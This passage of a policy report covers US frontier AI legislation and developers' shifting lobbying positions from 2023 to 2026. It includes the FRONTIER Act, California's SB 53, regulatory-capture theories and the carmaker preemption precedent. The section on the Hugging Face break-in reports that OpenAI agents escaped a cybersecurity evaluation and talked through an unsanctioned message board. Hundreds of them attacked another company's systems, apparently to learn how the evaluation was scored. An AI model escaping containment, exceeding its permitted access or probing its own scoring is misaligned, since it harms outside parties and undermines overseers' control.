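If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, after which the secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the government must justify the order. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

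This is the strongest power over a frontier model in any of the bills discussed so far, but it reverses the licensing idea of 2023. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer may proceed unless an official finds a reason to stop it. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Departments could no longer use export controls to halt a release for that reason, so developers would gain some protection from the executive branch along with their new duties.

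Obernolte and Trahan had narrowed the preemption clause since June. It now covered only certain rules on catastrophic risk and expressly exempted general laws, laws protecting minors, and rules for people who use or deploy AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, then backed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the clause had lost its three-year limit and was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the clause as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws.

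Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the new version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The preemption clause does not mention whistleblowers, so California's protections might have survived, but the bill itself would have offered nothing to employees in states without such a law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

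Two days before the bill was introduced, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and, without being asked to, broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

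The incident gave Congress an example of the loss of control that earlier debates had treated as hypothetical. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it when she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited it in support of a bipartisan "kill switch" bill with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to a news report posted by his office. When Anthropic disclosed that some of its own models had also caused security breaches, Trahan called for hearings and wrote, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," according to CFO Dive. Her co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee vote on it in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

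In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, requesting that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had bypassed during development or testing, if the models had accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The Hugging Face incident fits this description almost exactly. The proposal would also go beyond the FRONTIER Act, under which incident reports go to the government but, according to its sponsors' summary, developers are not required to warn the victim.

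### OpenAI's statement of 9 September

Lehane (2026) made OpenAI's broadest request for regulation since 2023 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before it adjourned. He said Congress should require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents, and agree on ways to measure progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. Developers, he said, should also have to show that their safeguards work and monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as pursuing a goal in ways that violate people's intentions or established boundaries.

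Lehane's main reason was the speed of progress. OpenAI's agents could already do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. He said AI was not yet improving itself without people, but he thought the trend called for more than voluntary commitments. He also cited the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had urged "extreme caution". Lehane wrote that safety should come first if certain safety standards could not be met without slowing down. He wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop.

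Lehane also made a political argument that democratic governments should take over from the leading laboratories, which largely set their own rules for the most serious risks. Finally, he argued that strict safeguards would help America lead, because people would not adopt AI they did not trust. In March 2025 OpenAI had used American leadership to argue for relief from state safety rules, and it now used the same goal to argue for mandatory national ones.

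The statement is a clear break with the "purely voluntary" partnership of March 2025, though it doesn't restore all of Altman's 2023 plan, because Lehane did not ask for licensing. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among Lehane's requests. But Lehane described that requirement as something OpenAI had adopted for its own model Astra, and he did not ask Congress to impose it on everyone. He asked for common testing requirements without specifying whether a model that failed would have to stay unreleased.

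The term "capability-based" is also vague. Such rules would apply to a model because of what it can do, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act start from the computing power used to train it. Capability is the better measure of danger, but legislators can't write it into law without choosing tests and passing scores. Like Altman in 2023, Lehane did not give a threshold. He said only that the rules should cover a handful of well-funded laboratories and should not become a way to restrict open models.

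Lehane endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Make AI auditors register and meet rules on independence and transparency |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by minors |
| AB 1864 | Make companies that produce synthetic genes, or the machines for making them, follow federal screening standards |

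OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI's abilities. The bills would burden OpenAI to very different degrees. The chatbot bill would govern its main consumer product, while the gene-synthesis bill regulates a different industry and the two auditing bills mostly regulate the people who would check OpenAI's work. By Stanciuc's account, Newsom had signed two of the four the day before the announcement, too late for the endorsement to affect them.

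OpenAI's negotiations over another California law, named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT, may be more telling. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, treats these negotiations as a sign of the company's new approach to the states.

On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for such a federal mandate. It was probably the first time OpenAI had supported one in a bill, but Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits in May 2023.

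### Whether OpenAI still wants a federal ceiling

The September statement does not mention preemption. Lehane praised the states for filling a vacuum. He described a process of "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws, these become a national baseline in practice, and Congress then writes the baseline into federal law. He added that harmonising the laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

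Lehane (2026) had been more explicit about the limits of this idea eight weeks earlier, on 15 July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wanted states to pass laws that "mirror one another" and cover only published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that going further would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws, and he argued that states should not manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. He hoped that federal legislation would establish "a single national frontier safety regime", though he also wrote that state laws would not all be identical and that federal and state efforts should reinforce one another.

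A single regime is hard to reconcile with a floor. OpenAI also praised the Obernolte–Trahan proposal in July and supported parts of the FRONTIER Act in September. Both contained a ceiling at the time, though OpenAI did not say that preemption was one of the parts of the Act it supported. The best reading is that OpenAI still preferred a ceiling on frontier safety rules in September but had stopped making it a condition. It had put relief from state law first in March 2025, without offering any binding duties, but by September 2026 it was putting binding duties first and not asking for that relief.

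Its preference applied only to frontier safety. In July Lehane had encouraged states to keep experimenting with laws on young people, electricity, the environment and education.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* on 1 November that OpenAI planned to propose "speed limits" for AI in the weeks after the November elections. These would be mandatory safeguards to keep people in control of the most powerful systems. OpenAI would also press Congress harder during the session that opened on 9 November. It planned proposals on jobs and international standards, and state legislation to give communities a say in how companies build data centres. The plans they described did not include preemption.

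Lehane gave VandeHei and Allen no figure for a speed limit and did not say who would enforce it. In May 2023, OpenAI's founders had floated an equally vague limit on the yearly growth of frontier capabilities.

### The critics' reading

One common interpretation is that OpenAI has no settled view on how strict the rules should be and prefers whichever government suits it best. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts Lehane's talk of reverse federalism with the money OpenAI's president gave to Leading the Future's campaign for preemption. Despite its headline, the article argues that the constant is "who holds the pen", meaning that OpenAI will accept state or federal rules as long as it helps to write them.

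The theory that OpenAI cares only about whether states or Congress regulate doesn't fit the facts very well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 mainly because a state was regulating frontier models, but in 2026 it supported state laws that did the same. If only the venue mattered, it should also have opposed SB 315, particularly because Illinois required the audits that California had dropped. A defender of the theory could reply that OpenAI backs state laws only to produce a version Congress can adopt nationally, and Lehane said nearly that. But a company that wanted only to escape state regulation would have had no reason to ask California to toughen SB 53.

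The claim about the pen is harder to refute, partly because almost any lobbying would fit it. Stanciuc similarly argues that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The claim could be tested if OpenAI had to choose between a strict bill it had not shaped and no bill at all. Lehane wrote that the company would support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed", but Congress has not yet forced it to make that choice.

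Brockman's donations are also weaker evidence than they look, since he gave in his own name and, as of June 2026, had no plans to give more. But OpenAI's president was still funding a campaign against state AI laws shortly before the company began praising them, which gives state legislators a reason to be wary.

### Stalled talks and Trahan's revision

OpenAI had asked Congress to act before it adjourned, but little happened in either chamber that autumn. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

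In the Senate, Ted Cruz's talks on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had stalled by late September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election. In October Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own framework on catastrophic risk, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. On the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

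On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later. The update changed the federal standard from a ceiling to a floor, so the stricter parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws would stay in force. In the opening of her release, as carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan calls the act hers and does not name Obernolte.

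| Federal proposal in 2026 | Effect on SB 53 and similar safety laws | Effect on other state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | States could not enforce them | Would also block restrictions on discrimination |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Federal rules would replace them; states could not regulate development for three years | Would block other laws on developing models but spare laws on their use |
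| FRONTIER Act, July | A federal ceiling on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no time limit | Would spare general laws, laws protecting minors and rules on use |
| Trahan's revision, November | A federal floor, leaving stricter state rules in force | Outside the catastrophic-risk rules |

The revision met the main objection of the state legislators who had written to Congress in June, but it also removed the uniformity that the July bill had offered the industry. Obernolte had promoted that bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. With the federal rules serving only as a minimum, the patchwork could keep growing, and developers would have to check each state for stricter rules. The extra work might be modest if states keep copying one another, as Lehane hopes. Otherwise, the companies would face new federal duties without the uniform rules that most of them had sought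 since 2025.

The revision is a fairly direct test for OpenAI because it would probably "materially raise the safety bar", Lehane's stated condition for supporting a bill, but would not create the single national regime he described in July.

### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a safety law for frontier models. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the RAISE Act and SB 315 were due to take effect on 1 January. At the federal level, developers still faced voluntary testing and executive pressure. OpenAI had said in September that it would work with other developers on common standards for monitoring their models, with or without government support. Such standards may spread good practice faster than a statute could, but a company could abandon them as freely as the July 2023 commitments.

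The outgoing Congress could still act before the new one meets on 3 January, though it would have only weeks to do what it had failed to do all year. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their framework would be more likely to become law than Trahan's bipartisan deal. Her revision may have been an attempt to reconcile the two. Democrats will control the committees in both chambers, so Cruz and Obernolte will lose much of their power to insist on preemption.

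They will not be able to pass a law alone, however. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, whose own framework asked Congress to override the states, can veto any bill. Federal minimum standards that states could exceed would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A bill blocking stricter state rules would need support from Democrats, who have just seen one author of that proposal abandon it.

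## Why the developers' positions changed

A motive that fits only OpenAI explains little about the industry, because the developers' positions did not all change in the same way. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency in 2023, for protection from state safety rules in 2025, and for mandatory federal rules in 2026. Google's position changed little over the same period. Anthropic was the only one of the six leading developers to endorse SB 53 before it passed.

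Critics and defenders have suggested that the companies wanted to shut out rivals, that their early support for rules committed them to nothing, that they adapted to a new president and to Chinese competition, that they had always preferred uniform federal rules, or that a sincere concern about AI weakened as money came in. More than one of these explanations may be true of the same company, but each would lead it to behave differently.

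The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) and a post on the LessWrong forum, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), track the companies' positions up to autumn 2025. Both come from people who want stricter rules, but they rely on public information and mostly agree. The institute lists no public stance for OpenAI on SB 53, while the post counts the company as an opponent and objects strongly to its letter to Newsom. The table combines their findings with the companies' own documents and later actions.

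| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable models | Opposed SB 1047; preferred federal rules | Voluntary federal testing in return for preemption | Compulsory federal testing and audits, then preemption (June); mandatory national rules (September) |
| Anthropic | Registration of large training runs; compulsory outside tests | Sought changes to SB 1047, then judged it probably worth having | Opposed the moratorium; endorsed SB 53 | Testing modelled on aviation safety; no preemption without stronger federal safeguards |
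| Google | Existing regulators rather than a new agency | Opposed SB 1047 | Preemption of state laws affecting frontier models | Ideas for an international framework from the head of Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Licences for models and data centres | Joint policy statement with Andreessen Horowitz | Warned against state approval requirements and 50 conflicting approaches | About $5 million in federal lobbying by June |
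| Meta | Open release of models; voluntary commitments | Opposed SB 1047 | Supported preemption; refused to sign the EU code of practice | Political committees for state races |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, called for a pause | Musk supported SB 1047 | No public stance on preemption or SB 53; signed one chapter of the EU code | Sued over Colorado's AI Act |

### Capture and the licensing proposals

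The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to suit themselves. A company that stands to gain millions from a rule will lobby hard for it, while each consumer loses too little to organise against it. One of the most valuable favours a government can grant is control over who may enter a market.

On the theory of regulatory capture, OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licences because they could afford the lawyers, auditors and secure data centres, and smaller rivals could not. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says AI has several of the features that make capture likely: the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the companies do.

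Marc Andreessen made the charge in a June 2023 essay, *AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), and again in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). He borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported a ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they would profit from illegal sales. In his version, the Baptists were researchers who feared AI and the bootleggers were executives who would gain from a government-protected cartel, though an executive could be both.

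Others soon agreed. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's Brain research team, called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" and said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. Andreessen invested in startups and LeCun's employer gave its models away, so both had something to lose from licensing. But Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in favour of regulation, wrote in Communications of the ACM that he too feared rules that would "entrench the incumbents".

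If the companies mainly wanted a barrier to entry, they should have asked for costly rules that also bound small firms, and kept asking as competition grew. OpenAI's and Microsoft's 2023 proposals fit this explanation only partly, because both exempted models below the frontier. A licence would have had little effect on a startup building on someone else's model, but it would have seriously hindered anyone releasing the weights of a leading model, so the accusation that companies wanted to block competitors is most convincing when it comes from Meta. Yet of the three executives LeCun named, only Altman ran a company that had proposed licences.

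SB 1047 spared small firms, and OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Defenders of the companies often cite this as decisive evidence that they did not want regulation as a barrier against small rivals. It is weaker evidence than that, because a company that wants such a barrier has no reason to welcome a law that burdens only large firms. Their opposition does show that they did not want regulation for its own sake, and it makes it harder to believe that they had spread fear of AI to get it.

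OpenAI later stopped supporting licensing, even though it was far larger than in 2023 and had more to protect, which is a more serious problem for the theory. Altman called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025. In June 2026 he went to Washington to argue against requiring government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

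### Capture as weak regulation

Stigler's model describes only one kind of capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term for any policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, including rules that are too weak or missing. In January and February 2024, they interviewed 17 policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They asked each expert what the companies wanted and then went through a list of ways to influence policy.

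Most of the experts worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other noted that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, an argument that is less convincing now.

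The study's sample was small and not random. The researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the interviews show what informed outsiders believed about the companies' aims. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

On this broader definition, the companies' conduct in 2025 looks much more like attempted capture than their conduct in 2023 does. OpenAI asked for relief from state safety rules without accepting a federal duty, and lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft sought a ten-year ban on enforcing nearly all state AI laws. Andreessen's own campaign against state laws would also count. None of this amounts to capture unless the resulting policy harms the public, which people who favour light regulation would deny.

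More recent research also looks for capture mainly in efforts to weaken or avoid rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they regard as capture mechanisms. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. OpenAI used versions of all three in March 2025. But a company may make these arguments because it believes them, so counting the arguments cannot establish a motive.

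*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower idea that companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical information. The study analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposed rules related to AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in submissions of the same length. Companies therefore do not seem to capture regulators through public comments alone, though the finding does not cover private meetings.

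### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and a venture capitalist, revived the accusation of regulatory capture. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

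Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Amodei published a rebuttal that stressed his agreement with Vice President Vance, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

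Sacks's claim about the states is hard to defend. Few state AI laws concern frontier safety, and Anthropic had endorsed only one of them, SB 53, which barely affected the startups Sacks worried about. Clark had also criticised New York's RAISE Act, the stricter of the two frontier safety bills that reached a governor that year.

A milder version of the charge is more plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. In a press release published by the California State Senate, Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Anthropic had the most to gain. It ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while xAI fell to seventh.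 But the companies that would have to catch up included Meta and xAI, which hardly need protection from Anthropic. It also does no harm that one company was already doing what the law requires, if the law is worth having.

### Cheap talk

A company gives up nothing by asking for regulation while no bill is likely to pass. If the companies' early support came without real commitment, one would expect them to have backed distant or vague rules and resisted specific ones that were close to becoming law.

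OpenAI's behaviour from 2022 to 2025 fits this closely. It proposed licences for future models while lobbying to lighten the European AI Act, and it opposed SB 1047 when the bill neared a final vote. In August 2025 it asked California to accept other commitments in place of the duties in SB 53. In its letter, OpenAI (2025) noted that it was the first American AI company to announce it would sign the EU's code of practice. It welcomed SB 53 once Newsom had signed it, and it endorsed four more California bills in September 2026 only after they had passed the legislature.

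Microsoft also fits this pattern. It proposed licences in 2023 but opposed approval requirements in 2025. Wei and colleagues observe that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Google and Meta had promised little in 2023, so their positions can't be explained by the theory that developers supported regulation only while doing so had no consequences. Unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, Musk supported SB 1047 when Newsom might well have signed it. His support may have been self-interested, since xAI was then behind its rivals and would have gained if they slowed down, although the bill would also have applied to xAI's next large models.

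Anthropic is the hardest case for this explanation, because its support for regulation had downsides for the company. It negotiated over SB 1047 while the bill was moving through the legislature, and before Newsom made his decision, it told him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it supported SB 53 while legislators were still debating it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic as a supporter alongside labour and civil society groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association to which Anthropic belonged, opposed it unless legislators amended it. A month after Anthropic's endorsement, a senior White House official was attacking the company by name. Anthropic then gave $40 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards.

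Yet Anthropic's support was weaker for more demanding rules. It endorsed SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did, but only cautiously accepted SB 1047. The LessWrong post argues that many readers took Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 as more supportive than it was. The post points out that someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing might sensibly prefer to wait for a better one. It also concluded in September 2025 that Anthropic basically opposed any regulation that went beyond transparency.

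In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress was unlikely to adopt such a system soon, so Anthropic risked little by proposing it.

### A new president and competition with China

If the companies simply told each government what it wanted to hear, their positions should have changed around Trump's election in November 2024 or the release of DeepSeek's R1 two months later, and again whenever the politics changed.

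Trump's election came too late to explain the main change in the developers' positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, under President Biden, and was already citing competition with China. Early that year, experts told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly invoked an "AI arms race" to warn officials against regulation. Google and Meta had also opposed strict rules for frontier models before Trump won.

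But the election does help explain what OpenAI and Microsoft stopped asking for. In 2024 OpenAI still said it wanted federal regulation of frontier models, but by March 2025 it was offering only voluntary cooperation. That May, Fortune reports, Altman told senators that America needed to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI companies increasingly presented themselves as essential to national security, and quotes both OpenAI and Anthropic doing so.

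In remarks quoted in the LessWrong post, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described "a pretty significant vibe shift" as people learned more about the technology, and suggested that the biggest risk might be "missing out on the opportunity". He also said that companies like OpenAI had become comfortable with how they were releasing their products. He may have been sincere. Two years of widespread use had not produced a catastrophe, and a reasonable person might have worried less about existing models as a result. But that would not justify dropping rules for the much more capable models that OpenAI's 2023 proposals covered.

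Anthropic changed its tone more than its position. Clark and Amodei answered Sacks by stressing how much they agreed with the administration, but the company had opposed it on both the moratorium and SB 53.

Trump's presidency and competition from China also cannot explain why OpenAI returned to supporting mandatory rules in 2026, since both continued. But other political conditions had changed. The government had started to review frontier models, voters were unhappy with AI, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company.

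### Uniform federal rules, and how carmakers came to want them

OpenAI's preferred account is that it has always wanted national rules. On this view, state regulation was the new development, and the company responded predictably. American industries have responded to state regulation by seeking federal preemption before.

In the early 1960s California was the only state with serious controls on car exhaust. It required a ventilation device in cars from the 1961 model year. As the largest state market for new cars, it then pressed manufacturers into promising exhaust controls for 1967 models, according to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act*. Congress authorised national emission standards in 1965. *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution*, a 1985 paper by Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, argues that carmakers stopped resisting federal rules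 because other states were likely to follow California. Building cars to one national standard was much cheaper than building them to many different ones.

In 1967 Congress gave carmakers the preemption they wanted by barring states from adopting "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles", as quoted in a Federalist Society article. It exempted California, which could keep stricter standards. A 1970 law review article, *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, criticized the clause as "misguided" and said it severely restricted what the other states could do. *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)* recounts that Congress passed much tougher federal standards that same year, despite heavy lobbying by the industry. By asking for federal rules, the carmakers had helped give the federal government a power it later used to impose standards they opposed.

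Technology companies followed the same path on privacy. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018. By August, the New York Times reported that Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were lobbying the first Trump administration for a federal law that would override California's and give them more freedom. The following month, executives from Google, Amazon and Apple told the Senate Commerce Committee that they supported a federal privacy law. California's law does not fully explain the companies' position, because Microsoft had been asking for federal legislation since 2005. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill that would have preempted most state privacy laws, but California politicians objected and it never reached the floor. Google was still asking for a national approach to privacy in March 2025.

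Google fits this explanation best, since its position barely changed from 2023 to 2025. Meta also objected to state rules when they appeared, though it had shown less interest in federal ones. Anthropic shared the preference for a single federal standard but would not give up state laws while waiting for it. Anthropic had addressed its 2023 proposals to the federal government, and Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that federal regulation might be best in theory. The Future of Life Institute therefore seems mistaken in thinking that Anthropic departed from an earlier, state-oriented approach when it wrote in 2025 that frontier safety was best handled federally.

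OpenAI and Microsoft fit this explanation less well. Both consistently preferred federal action, but that could mean a licence or a voluntary partnership, which affect a developer very differently. The carmakers accepted binding standards in exchange for uniform rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for uniform rules without accepting binding standards, perhaps because it hoped that a Republican Congress would not demand them. The carmakers' approach became more attractive after the Senate struck the moratorium and Congress left preemption out of the defence bill.

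OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposed that Congress require audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The proposal resembles the deal carmakers accepted, except that carmakers settled for two standards, the federal one and California's. AI developers would gain little from preemption if California were exempt, because its law is one of only three state laws on frontier safety.

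### Concern that weakened or lost the argument

The most sympathetic explanation is that some executives meant what they said in 2023, but commercial pressure then weakened their concern or gave more influence to people who didn't share it. If so, the change should have been greatest at companies founded partly to make AI safe, safety-minded staff should have objected or left, and new evidence of danger might have revived the concern.

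OpenAI shows some of these signs. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for an international authority, left in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the company's long-term safety team with him, resigned the same week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Three months later, OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, while some of its employees signed a letter supporting the bill. In 2026 staff pressure helped end Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future. People at the company evidently held different views, and those who wanted binding rules did not control its policy in 2024 or 2025. This does not show that Altman had changed his mind, because he may never have been as concerned as Sutskever.

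Investors' money alone does not explain the developers' positions well. Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and wanted relief from state AI laws, but Anthropic opposed the moratorium. If investors dictated its policy, Anthropic would presumably have at least stayed silent.

Commercial pressure may have had a subtler effect. The rules Anthropic proposed became less demanding each year from 2023 to 2025, though it gave reasons for this, including the immaturity of testing. In July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still got the review's highest grade, a C+.

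Both Anthropic and OpenAI then asked for stricter rules in 2026, when commercial pressure was probably at its greatest. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that both were preparing to go public when OpenAI made its September statement. This timing is hard to explain if their concern simply shrank as revenue grew. It makes more sense if executives responded to evidence of what the newest models could do, as Lehane said OpenAI had. But a public offering also gives a company a reason to look responsible, and a developer worried about competition might want a law that stops its rivals from cutting corners.

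### Two readings of OpenAI's 2026 proposals

OpenAI's requests to strengthen SB 53 in August and to regulate frontier developers nationally in September are consistent with both a renewed concern about safety and a plan to burden competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He argues that the August proposals could create a "moat" by making smaller developers pay for monitoring staff and technology, though he adds that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made the same point about costs a year earlier, when it asked Newsom for lighter rules and wrote that large firms could absorb them but young ones often could not.

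These rules would be an unusual moat, since SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies above a high revenue threshold and Lehane wanted similarly narrow federal rules. Such rules could burden Meta or xAI, but would do little to a startup unless legislators later lowered the threshold. OpenAI was also asking for precautions it had already taken itself, and it said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It would naturally prefer competitors to face the same burdens.

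The case for suspicion rests more on the June blueprint, to which Lehane's September statement refers Congress for the details of a federal framework. The blueprint would require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, once the government had the staff to do it. But officials could only recommend changes, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and outside assessors the safeguards would depend on. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* also supports preempting state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists.

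By September OpenAI was asking for more regulation, and it left preemption out of the statement itself. In the meantime, the break-in at Hugging Face had given OpenAI strong evidence that its own precautions were inadequate. It had also given Congress a reason to regulate the company whether or not it agreed.

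## How much the industry shaped the 2023 turn

In 2023 frontier AI developers warned of catastrophe, and governments began making policy on it. By 2025 most of the developers had stopped asking for binding safety rules, and Washington had lost interest too. If governments' concern rose and fell with the industry's, perhaps the industry created that concern, and the danger was never serious.

This argument depends on three claims: that governments followed the developers' lead in taking up the subject, that they later followed the developers' lead in dropping it, and that the developers' reasons for speaking up are evidence about the danger.

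A subtler version of the argument doesn't require lobbying. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The group, which campaigns on present-day harms from AI, argues that both attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and politics. On this view, ideas that flatter an industry gain money and an audience more easily than others do.

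### From the March white paper to Bletchley

Britain had the furthest to move toward regulation. In a white paper published on 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK Government planned to leave AI to existing regulators. Ministers thought it "premature" to take specific action on models like the one behind ChatGPT (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

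The Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause at about the same time. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, strict certification and liability for harm. It appeared almost two months before Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

In early April President Biden watched an aide use ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. Diamond reports in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that AI had already been a priority in the West Wing for weeks. That spring Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, invited in Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and his colleagues, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's risks.

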